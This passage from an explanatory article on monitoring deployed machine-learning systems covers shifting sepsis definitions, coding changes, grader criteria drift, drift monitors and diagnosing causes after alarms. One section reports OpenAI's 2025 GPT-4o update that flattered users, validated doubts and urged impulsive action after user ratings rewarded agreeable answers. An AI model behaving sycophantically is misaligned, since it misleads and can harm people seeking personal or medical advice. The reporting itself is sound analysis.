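| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUROC, patients admitted after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
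| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The model ranks postoperative patients almost as well as it ranks patients overall under SEP-1, but not much better than chance under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The SEP-1 result is less certain because only 55 of these 9,704 patients had sepsis by that definition. The median time from arrival to the onset of sepsis also differed, at 1.7 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event and 5.8 hours for SEP-1, so a score that rises after three hours could be too late under the Adult Sepsis Event definition but an early warning under SEP-1.

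Dutta and colleagues also tracked the model's performance week by week and detected no drift, but the choice of definition changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. The study does not follow a hospital through an actual change of definition. However, scoring the same visits three times isolates the effect of the definition, because the patients stay the same, as they would not in a comparison of one year with the next.

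Such a switch is plausible because the Adult Sepsis Event is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital mortality, which could give hospitals a reason to adopt it for their models as well. The switch would immediately lower the AUROC at these hospitals from 0.89 to 0.85, and an engineer who didn't know about it might look for a fault in the model. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, treats the definitions as different prediction targets and warns that a lower score on a stricter target is not evidence of a worse model. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports large effects even from small variations within Sepsis-3.

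Some outcomes are more stable than others. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* contrasts sepsis, whose criteria experts have revised repeatedly, with death in hospital, whose definition typically stays the same. The invented hospital's outcome falls between the two, because it combines death with transfer to intensive care, which depends on admission policy.

### A new coding standard

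In October 2015 the United States switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which has about five times as many codes. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a neural network on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 and tracked how well it predicted heart failure and stroke. The AUROC declined gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, even though the researchers had translated the old codes into new ones with the official conversion tables. Some codes became about twice as common after the switch.

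This time the data did change, and a monitor on code frequencies could have raised an alarm, but it could not have shown whether the patients had changed or only the coding. Claims record both the earlier illnesses and the later diagnoses as codes, so the decline could come from the inputs, the labels or both. Lee and colleagues tried to correct the decline by reweighting the old patients to resemble those from the first three months after the switch, but predictions improved only slightly.

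The switch had a fixed date, so anyone who used these data could have noted it in advance. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* adds that a new regulation can make drug or procedure records appear or disappear from one day to the next.

Labels computed from laboratory values may be less exposed to such changes. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, calibration shifted over time for the delirium and sepsis models, whose labels came from discharge codes. The researchers suspect that the kidney injury model differed because its labels came from a fixed rule applied to laboratory results, but they did not thoroughly analyse the cause.

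### Criteria that change during grading

Often no later outcome shows whether a language model's answer was good, so people grade it. Their standards can change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine programmers using EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks of a model's output. Eight of them worked on a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

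Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing every answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After they saw how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Suppose 30 of 100 answers contain at least one entity that isn't a proper noun, but only 6 fail the looser requirement. The failure rate then drops from 30% to 6% although the answers are the same.

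Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Consistent grades don't prove that the standard stayed the same. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to match earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad.

A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't show how common criteria drift is among professional graders. The participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along rather than changed their minds, but the difference hardly matters for monitoring, because grades from the beginning and end of a session follow different standards either way.

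A later paper, *RubricCraft* (2026), also observes that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs people have seen. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a language model could revise the criteria without human grades. The model rewrote the parts of a grading guide on which a panel of model judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that a guide written by the same family of models it is used to grade can absorb that family's standard. High agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they apply the standard people want.

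### A quality that no release test measured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

The evaluations on stored prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests over the testers' impressions.

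OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. This is a narrower failure than overlooking the problem entirely, and probably a common one, since it's much easier to write a principle than a test for it.

A monitor on user satisfaction would probably have recorded the fault as an improvement. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for this update, and it believes such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

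The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, early use and users' comments had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a three-day delay exposed many people to the problem.

Use of the service had also changed. OpenAI writes that many people now asked for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone who wants a birthday poem. The case combines a changed component, a wider scope of use and a missing test. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the update was. Afterwards, the company began to add sycophancy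 tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such behaviour even when usage figures look good.

### Monitors for requirements

Several kinds of monitor can detect changed requirements, and they miss different things.

| Monitor | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Executable checks | A system that breaks the written rule | A written rule that is out of date |
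| Named owner and review date | A rule that no longer fits | Changes between reviews, or an owner who signs without looking |
| Notices from regulators and coding bodies | New laws, definitions and codes | Decisions inside the hospital |
| Complaints | Qualities nobody had specified | Harm that people can't notice, such as a page that never came |
| Logged cases rescored under a new rule | The effect of a written change | Anything the log doesn't contain |
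| Relabelled samples | A change in the graders' standard | Views that the graders don't share with users |
| Overrides, appeals and falling use | A change nobody has written down | The reason for it |

An executable check is a requirement that a program can test. *Requirements-driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-adaptive Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes such requirements for a simulated crossing of a railway and a highway. One allows fewer than 350 vehicles on the highway at any time, and another requires the gates to open or close in four seconds when the light is above 20 lux. If the authorities lowered the limit to 300 vehicles, the program would keep testing for 350 until someone edited it. Each check therefore needs a date, a version number and a person responsible for keeping it current.

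The invented hospital's record for its paging threshold might look like this.

| Entry | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Check | The system pages at 0.10 or higher and at no lower score | The system pages at 0.20 or higher and at no lower score |
| Reason | A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | A miss costs four times as much |
| Owner | Deputy chief nurse | Deputy chief nurse |
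| Next review | 1 March 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

If the new version takes effect but an engineer forgets to change the paging system, the check fails as soon as the system sends a page for a score between 0.10 and 0.20. When the nurse shortage ends, the owner can also see from the stated reason that the threshold depended on the shortage.

Version dates also protect comparisons over time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports how often automatic evaluators in an educational AI service raised flags before and after their rules were revised. The team had already tightened one evaluator's rule before the study began, so that evaluator's "before" figure was lower than the original rule would have given. RULERS, a method described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), guards against this by storing grading criteria in numbered bundles that nobody can edit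 later. It also requires the grading model to cite evidence for each score. Weyns and colleagues want people to be able to audit the evidence that a system meets its requirements, and to update that evidence before the system begins any operation the old evidence didn't cover.

Few methods exist for deciding which checks to write. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, nine reported a lack of monitoring standards and only two addressed it. Thirty reported organisational and skill gaps, and ten addressed those. The reviewers list open problems, including how to specify what a monitor should cover, who owns the requirements, and how to carry thresholds over when a model changes. They propose that every monitor be traceable to the requirement behind it, so that a new policy prompts a review of the thresholds that depend on it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier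 review of 136 studies by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), discusses drift, poor data, unfamiliar inputs and violations of safety, fairness and privacy as problems of deployed models, but does not include changed requirements among them.

### Rescoring and relabelling old cases

Once a new rule is written down, the hospital can apply it to old cases before it takes effect. Suppose last month's log contains 600 pages for scores between 0.10 and 0.20, and 14% of those patients deteriorated. A threshold of 0.20 would have spared the nurses 516 needless pages, but they also would not have been paged about the 84 patients who deteriorated. Staff who see how many patients would have been missed may decide that a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm after all, much as the programmers revised their criteria when they saw real outputs.

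When a label is redefined, past predictions can be rescored only if the log contains the data that the new definition uses. To compare three definitions of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues needed the times of cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. A hospital that had stored only "sepsis: yes or no" could not have made the comparison. Rescoring is also impossible if the new definition depends on a test that nobody ordered. Even when rescoring is possible, the old outcomes reflect treatment that the old alerts prompted.

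A team can have a language model regrade logged text under the new criteria, but the model's verdicts may hardly respond to them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this kind of grading on 1,000 medical conversations, with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, by reversing the meaning of the criteria. A judge that applied the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but this one did so in 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some faulty reversals may remain, but they would have to be very common to explain such low rates. A team that relied on this judge could conclude that a new rule made little difference when the judge had largely failed to apply it.

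A changed verdict also doesn't prove that the new rule works. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a reviewing model to compare an answer's grades under the old and new criteria. The model is instructed to approve a revision only if the new failure follows from a justified change, and to reject revisions that exclude valid answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* measured both how often each evaluator raised a flag and how many known serious failures it caught, because a rule that flags nothing would look excellent on the first measure alone. But it also replaced single judges with panels when it changed the rules, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the new rules.

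Having reviewers regrade old cases can reveal a change in their judgement that has not yet become a rule. The hospital could mix 100 old cases into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones are old. Suppose reviewers usually reverse about 5 of their earlier grades in such a sample, and this time they reverse 20. If 18 of the 20 went from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", the standard has become stricter. If 10 went each way, the reviewers have probably become less consistent.

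### Changes nobody writes down

In many organisations, staff change how they work months before anyone updates the documents, if anyone ever does. Suppose the hospital is short of nurses but nobody has reconsidered the threshold of 0.10. The nurses used to dismiss 40% of the pages for scores between 0.10 and 0.20 without calling a doctor, and now they dismiss 70%. They still dismiss 15% of the pages for higher scores. The nurses are acting as if the threshold had moved to 0.20, and the hospital should ask them why.

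The same pattern could arise if treatment had improved and fewer of these patients deteriorated, or if new nurses misunderstood the pages. The outcomes help to rule out the first explanation, because if 14% of the patients in this range still deteriorate, the risk has not fallen. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools and studies make comparatively little use of human feedback, although nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts in 2020.

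Other signs of changed requirements depend on who knows about the model's decision. A refused borrower can appeal, and a rise in successful appeals suggests that the lender's staff no longer agree with the model's rule. A patient whose score was too low for the system to page a doctor doesn't know there was a decision to appeal. Falling use is informative only where people can choose whether to use the model, as when doctors stop opening the screen that shows its scores.

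Some unwritten changes produce none of these signs. Suppose the intensive-care unit is short of beds and its doctors begin to accept only the sickest patients. Fewer ward patients now meet the model's definition of deterioration, although they are as ill as before, so the recorded rate of deterioration falls at every score. A monitor on the labels would detect this and report a concept shift, but retraining would make the model underestimate these patients' risk. The hospital can find out what happened only by asking the doctors who decide on admissions.

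## Finding the cause after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Staff replace a worn sensor, repair a broken data feed, and collect new data for a new environment. Retraining the model regardless of the cause can make matters worse.

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) describes a batch of data in which a fault has made 80% of the labels unrelated to the inputs. Suppose an interface in the invented hospital, where 4% of patients deteriorate, shuffles 80% of the outcomes among patients. Of the patients with a true risk of 50%, only 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 4% = 13.2% would then be recorded as deteriorating. A model retrained on these records would give them a score of about 0.13, so with a paging threshold of 0.15, the system would page nobody about some of the sickest patients on the ward.

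A model retrained on faulty inputs can start making errors when the inputs are fixed. If every blood-pressure cuff reads 15 points too high, the retrained model can learn that a reading of 103, which means a true pressure of 88, is dangerous. It will work well until someone repairs the cuffs, and then it will page nurses about patients whose pressure really is 103.

In Leest and colleagues' online-shop example, page visits from younger users suddenly drop, and other records can help tell the three explanations apart.

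| Explanation | Where to look | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign has temporarily drawn in older shoppers | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave | Market news and competitors' prices | Retrain |
| Someone has changed a data format, and the stored inputs are out of date | Time stamps of the stored inputs, error logs of the data pipeline | Repair the pipeline |

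These records usually belong to different teams. The survey also found that engineers often document their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so whoever is on call may not know what a colleague considered normal.

### Monitors at several points

Monitors at different points between the sensor and the decision can help narrow down the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a controller steers using these estimates. One monitor checks the images and another checks the network's outputs. The researchers expected a degraded camera to change only the images, and a new airport to change both.

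Each monitor is a martingale, a running bet that limits false alarms. A small neural network compares two samples and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the bet's capital by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100. Even if every prediction is correct, the monitor needs 13 samples to raise an alarm.

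The researchers compared their monitors with conformal martingales, which are based on bets about how unusual each new sample is. They ran 100 trials in the simulator, then ran tests with a small robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and uses a camera to steer towards a docking target.

| Change | Mean samples to alarm, new monitors | Mean samples to alarm, conformal martingales |
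|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, degraded camera | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Aircraft, new airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Robot, degraded camera | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Robot, new starting point | 18.20 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. The paper claims detection up to five times faster than earlier work, but the largest ratio between these averages is 3.2. The robot's images were real, but the researchers degraded them artificially.

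They also tested how much the choice of repair matters. Before any change, the mean squared error of the aircraft's position estimates was 0.17. The table gives the error after a change and each possible repair.

| Change | No repair | Retrain on all data equally | Retrain with more weight on recent data | Replace the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
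| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

Retraining on degraded images helped here, probably because the simulator still supplied the correct positions as labels, unlike the hospital interface that shuffled the outcomes. Replacing the camera helped much more, but in a simulation that means going back to clean images, so its near-perfect result was almost certain in advance.

In a longer simulation, changes occurred at random over 1,000 iterations. Repairs prompted by the monitors prevented every crash, while scheduled maintenance, which applied both repairs at fixed intervals, allowed an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. Much of this difference comes from the simulation's design, in which the aircraft crashed if a change went 45 iterations without repair. When maintenance took place every 100 iterations, any change in the first 55 iterations after maintenance led to a crash. With about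 ten changes per run, this rule alone would produce about 5.5 crashes. When maintenance was twice as frequent as the changes, it gave a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 compared with 0.281) but still allowed crashes.

### A degraded camera also changes the outputs

Hindy and colleagues' results contradict their premise that a degraded camera leaves the outputs unchanged. In another experiment, the image monitor raised the alarm after an average of 15.51 degraded samples, and the output monitor after 26.15. At the new airport, the output monitor took an average of 16.41 samples and the image monitor 22.72. Both monitors eventually go off in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on which one goes off first. The expected monitor went off first in every trial.

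The premise holds if the network still estimates the position accurately from poor images, but then the fault does little harm. Here the fault raised the error fivefold. Wrong estimates change the outputs directly. In a working aircraft, they also steer the plane off its usual path, which changes later outputs.

The order of the alarms may be less reliable outside this experiment. The researchers degraded the images a little more at each step, which let the image monitor reach the threshold before the other monitor. If a lens cracked suddenly, both monitors could reach it at the thirteenth sample.

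A new environment can also be mistaken for a faulty sensor. The researchers made the aircraft weave more widely at the new airport because its runway was wider, so the outputs were bound to change. If a new runway had the same width but paler concrete, only the images might change, and a technician would replace a working camera.

More specific monitors can help identify the cause of an alarm. The researchers added one that tracks image features sensitive to brightness. When they darkened the images, this monitor was the first to raise an alarm in 89% of trials, and it raised no alarm for the other two changes.

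### Causal maps of the system

A larger system has too many parts to diagnose from the order of two alarms. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing the system and its surroundings as a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In their example, one model predicts which customers will leave, another ranks promotional offers, and staff decide who receives an offer. If the ranking shifts, the map guides an engineer through three questions:

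1. Which part of the system did the shift start in? If the inputs to the ranking model are stable, the ranking team should investigate. If the inputs have shifted too, the question passes to the team that supplies them.
2. Which component in that part could have caused it? The map includes operating records such as parsing errors, the age of the data and the model version.
3. If no internal fault explains the shift, could a known change in the world do so? Examples are a service outage or a different mix of customers.

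At each point on the map, the test is whether a variable has changed more than its direct causes can explain. Suppose younger users average 20 visits a week and older users 8. If the share of younger users falls from 50% to 30%, that change alone should lower the overall average from 14 to 11.6. If the average falls to 9, something else has also changed, such as users' behaviour or the way the system counts visits.

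If the pipeline records are normal and no known outside event explains the alarm, the procedure ends with the answer "cannot determine". The cause could still be an unrecorded internal fault or an unknown event that affected the customers.

The map is a proposal that its developers had not yet evaluated. It would need records that trace each decision back to its source data, but current tools usually trace whole tables or columns instead of individual rows. Teams would also have to update the map whenever the system changed.

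### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Once labels arrive, an engineer can calculate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from input shift and how much from concept shift. In the earlier example, a ward receives more complicated patients. Suppose the model also gets worse at assessing both groups.

| | Share of ward, before | Share of ward, after | Error rate, before | Error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
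| Routine patients | 80% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Complicated patients | 20% | 50% | 20% | 28% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 8% | 18% |

The error rate has risen from 8% to 18%. With the new mix of patients and the old error rate for each patient group, it would have been 12.5%. By this calculation, input shift accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the rise and concept shift for the other 5.5.

Changing the error rates first gives a different split. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall rate would have been 12%, so concept shift accounts for 4 points and input shift for 6. The two splits differ because the changes compound. More complicated patients arrived, and the model had become worse at assessing them.

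*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) removes the dependence on order by comparing the old and new error rates on one shared mix of patients. Let R_old and R_new be the error rates for each kind of patient, and let S be the shared mix. The total change is the sum of three steps:

- from the old mix to S, with R_old;
- from R_old to R_new, with the mix held at S;
- from S to the new mix, with R_new.

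If 35% of the patients in S are complicated, the error rate goes from 8% to 10.25%, then to 15%, then to 18%. Input shift accounts for the first and last steps, a total of 5.25 points, and concept shift accounts for the middle step, 4.75 points. A different S would give a somewhat different split. S should include only kinds of patients present in both periods. If the hospital had no transplant patients before, it has no old error rate for them, so it can't calculate whether the model has become worse at assessing them.

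The parts can also have opposite signs, as *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out. Suppose the hospital moves all the complicated patients to another ward while the error rate for routine patients rises from 5% to 8%. The overall rate stays at 8% because an input shift that lowers it by 3 points cancels a concept shift that raises it by 3.

The calculation needs labels from both periods. The old labels and the new inputs are enough to estimate the 12.5%, but estimating the new error rates requires new labels in each group. With 200 newly labelled complicated patients, the estimate of 28% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is fairly good evidence of a rise from 20%. With 200 routine patients, the estimate of 8% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise from 5% could be chance.

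Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study differences such as wage gaps. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) reviews methods that go further by assigning parts of the change to individual inputs. Many of these methods require a known causal graph or assume a particular form of model.

### A broken pipeline can look like concept shift

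Even an exact split doesn't identify the cause, because a fault in the data can change the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. The service counts each user's listening by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If the join fails for some users, the software records their activity as zero.

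Suppose 10% of users are really inactive, and 60% of inactive users cancel, compared with 10% of active users. The share of users whose recorded activity is zero could rise to 55% for two reasons.

| Situation | Recorded as inactive | Of these, cancel | Of all users, cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Many users stop listening | 55% | 60% | 37.5% |
| The join fails for a random half of users | 55% | 19% | 15% |

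The activity counts are the same in the last two rows. Once the labels arrive, the failed join looks like a concept shift, because far fewer "inactive" users cancel than before, although no user has changed. A model retrained on these data would learn that inactivity is a weak warning sign, and would underestimate the risk of inactive users after someone repaired the join. A flag that records whether the join succeeded for each user would reveal the fault on the first day.

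The cause also matters when estimating accuracy before labels arrive. The researchers tested two methods on real subscription data with artificial changes. One reweights the old labelled users to resemble the new ones, which assumes that the users changed. The other, optimal transport, matches new records to old ones and carries over the old labels, which assumes that only the way the data was recorded changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score.

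| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption about the cause, each method did worse than assuming that performance had not changed at all.

Their own method copies each known pipeline fault onto old labelled data, reweights those data to match the current users, and runs the model on the result. Repeating the run without one of the faults estimates how much repairing that fault would help. In a 12-week illustration with five artificial faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much harm it did. In week 6, the join to the user-profile table failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed list of payment types did more harm. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity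 records would have lowered the F1 score.

The method generally gave better estimates than the alternatives on the datasets tested. But the researchers supplied all or part of the correct list of faults, so the tests don't show what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled for reasons the researchers did not establish.

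### Language models that propose causes

The methods so far need someone to list the possible causes in advance. Rauba and colleagues built a system, H-LLM, in which a language model suggests them. It works in four stages:

1. A standard drift detector raises an alarm.
2. The language model receives summary statistics from before and after the change and proposes causes, each with a confidence score. In one example, it noticed a negative insulin value and proposed data-entry errors.
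3. It proposes repairs for those causes, such as removing impossible values and retraining.
4. The system tries each repair on test data from after the change and adopts the best one only if it beats doing nothing.

The main test was a simulated diabetes prediction task. The researchers changed the relation between the inputs and diabetes, and also corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. With two corrupted columns, accuracy was 0.93 with H-LLM, 0.70 with ordinary retraining and 0.44 with no retraining. With eight corrupted columns, the corresponding figures were 0.68, 0.50 and 0.45. Ordinary retraining on partly corrupted data still gave better accuracy than no retraining, because the model also had a real change to learn.

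The researchers then corrupted columns in five public datasets by multiplying the values by a constant. H-LLM did best on all five, but by varying margins. In one set of tests, its accuracy was 0.56 on flight data, against 0.54 for the best alternative, and 0.73 on forest data, against 0.52.

These faults are easy to find in summary statistics. In a separate test of the diagnoses, H-LLM identified the corrupted variable more reliably as the corruption became larger and more frequent. A blood pressure cuff that reads 103 instead of 88 produces no impossible value. A language model given the same statistics as any other monitor has no more information, so it can suggest checking the cuff but can't rule out a real rise in pressure.

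The fourth stage also makes it hard to tell how much the diagnoses contribute. A system that tries many repairs and keeps the best can succeed even if its diagnosis is wrong. For example, removing extreme values could improve accuracy whether they came from a faulty sensor or a typing error. *EvalRx* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses and repairs large AI models, warns against treating a successful repair as proof of the proposed cause. It suggests comparing repair searches with and without a diagnosis, using the same amount of computation for each. The testing stage also needs representative, labeled data from after the change, which a hospital may not have for weeks.

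No independent group appears to have repeated the H-LLM tests, which used a simulated diabetes task and artificially corrupted public data. Guan and colleagues, in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, describe them as evaluations "across healthcare and finance", which makes them sound closer to practice than they were. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a more cautious design that handles known failures with fixed rules, uses language models only for incidents that require context, and includes a step that decides whether a person must approve the repair.

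### When the answer should be "undetermined"

Some causes produce identical data, so a method forced to choose between them without further evidence can only guess. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured this with a monitor meant to identify the type of shift. One classifier predicts from the inputs alone whether a case is old or new, and a second also uses the outcome. If the outcome improves the prediction, P(Y|X) has changed and the monitor reports a concept shift. If only the inputs distinguish old cases from new ones, it reports an input shift.

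The monitor can return a third result, "incomparable", when the inputs alone are enough to tell almost perfectly whether a case is old or new. Adding the outcome can then barely improve the classification, so a small improvement is not evidence that P(Y|X) stayed the same. This would happen at a hospital that had treated only adults and now treats only children.

On artificial data streams with clear changes, the monitor correctly identified the type of change every time, after 500 to 1,650 cases. The diagnosis also saved labels. After a pure input shift, the monitor's policy was to leave the model alone, while retraining used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. In borderline cases, however, a version that did not correct for repeated testing named a type in 63% of runs, and its answers split about evenly between the two types, which Oda calls "confident coin flips". A statistically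 valid version required more evidence, but it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to report clear changes.

These results come from a single-author preprint that used mostly artificial data. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected concept shifts 1,000 cases later. The monitor doesn't check the data pipeline, so it would probably report the music service's failed join as a concept shift and recommend retraining.

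Allowing "undetermined" as an answer helps only if the system uses it when the evidence is missing. Klymenko's software can return this answer, but with one sensor channel it did so for only 28 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected, and it mistook most of the others for real changes. Returning "undetermined" for every slow change would have avoided those errors but left many real changes undiagnosed.

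An "undetermined" result is most useful if it lists the remaining explanations and a measurement that would separate them. Suppose blood-pressure readings on one ward rise by 15 points overnight. The alarm message could list "new cuffs or a change in the patients" and include a request for a nurse to remeasure ten patients with a cuff from another ward. If the second cuff consistently reads about 15 points lower, a check against a calibrated instrument will show which cuff is wrong. Until then, the nurses can measure blood pressure by hand for any patient whose score depends on it.

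## Designing the monitors and testing them

Each of the seven sources breaks a different assumption about the hospital's model. The hospital can therefore design its monitors by listing the assumptions and choosing, for each, a signal that changes when the assumption fails. In this example, the hospital has five wards and admits 125 patients a week, five of whom deteriorate.

| Source | Assumption | Signal | Reference data | Threshold |
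|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Cuffs and probes read correctly | Average of ten paired readings from a ward instrument and a calibrated one | The calibrated instrument | 8 points for blood pressure, 2 for oxygen saturation |
| Data-path fault | Values reach the model unchanged and on time | The eight inputs of a fictitious patient | The values staff entered for that patient | Any difference |
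| Input shift | Patients resemble those in the training records | Daily average of each input on each ward, and ten hospital-wide figures | The same weeks in the past two years, or the training records for a new ward | Running sum above 8 |
| Concept shift | The same readings carry the same risk | Deteriorations among patients without a page, in groups with similar readings | Observed rates at the last validation | Running sum above 7 |
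| Model error | The model finds enough deteriorations in every age group | Share of deteriorations without an earlier page, by age group | The written requirement | More misses than the requirement allows |
| Changed component | The live system gives the approved scores | Scores of 200 stored records, rerun every night | Scores from the approved version | A difference above 0.001 |
| Changed requirement | The written rules match what the hospital wants | Official notices, overdue reviews, and the share of pages that nurses dismiss | The requirement record and last quarter's dismissals | A new notice, a missed review, or a rise of 20 points in dismissals |

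The fictitious patient needs new laboratory values every hour. If the values stayed the same, a feed that repeated old results would pass the test. The software must also exclude this patient from the statistics and from paging.

The concept-shift monitor counts only patients for whom no page was sent, because the treatment that follows a page can change the outcome. It therefore can't detect a change in risk among high-scoring patients. To detect such a change, the hospital would need something like the comparison of untreated patients that Feng and colleagues propose.

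Every alarm also needs a deadline, a response and a person who will carry it out.

| Source | Acceptable delay | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One month | Withdraw the instrument and remeasure its patients | Equipment technician |
| Data-path fault | One hour | Stop the affected scores and return to manual checks | Interface engineer on call |
| Input shift | Three weeks | Check the model on the new patients, and warn the ward meanwhile | Data scientist and head nurse |
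| Concept shift | Ten weeks | Rule out a data fault, then recalibrate | Data scientist and intensive-care consultant |
| Model error | Six months | Tell nurses to disregard low scores in that group, then correct the model | Clinical safety officer |
| Changed component | One day | Restore the approved version | Software engineer |
| Changed requirement | One month | Rescore old cases and revise the rule | Deputy chief nurse |

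The hospital would like most of these deadlines to be shorter. It accepts ten weeks for detecting a concept shift only because the outcomes arrive so slowly. Pooling outcomes with four similar hospitals could cut that to about two weeks, if the change reached all five.

### Taking one monitor away

Each row below shows what a monitor contributes by describing what happens without it. A failure from the source that monitor watches goes undetected, is found much later, or is mistaken for something else.

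| Monitor removed | Failure left uncovered | What the other monitors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated instruments | Worn oxygen probes read three points too high | Possibly an input shift, as if the patients had become healthier |
| Fictitious patient | Tuesday's lactate results arrive again as new | Little, because they are real results with ordinary values |
| Inputs by ward | A transplant ward opens | Missed deteriorations, months later |
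| Outcomes of patients without a page | A new virus makes familiar readings more dangerous | More misses in the six-monthly review |
| Misses by age group | The model has always understated young patients' risk | Nothing, because the earlier data contain the same error |
| Nightly rerun | A new version gives lower scores | Fewer high scores, which could also mean healthier patients |
| Requirement record and dismissals | The new night team wants earlier pages | Nothing |

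### A budget for false alarms

The input monitor alone has 50 signals: eight inputs on each of five wards and the ten hospital-wide figures. If the hospital tests each signal once a day at the 1% level and nothing changes, it can expect

50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180

false alarms a year, or one every two days. If real changes cause another four, only about 2% of alarms are real.

At the same false-alarm rate per decision, a monitor that makes decisions more often raises more false alarms a day. A factory monitor that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 1% gives about 29 false alarms a day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares industrial detectors at a rate of 0.1%, which would still give this monitor about three a day.

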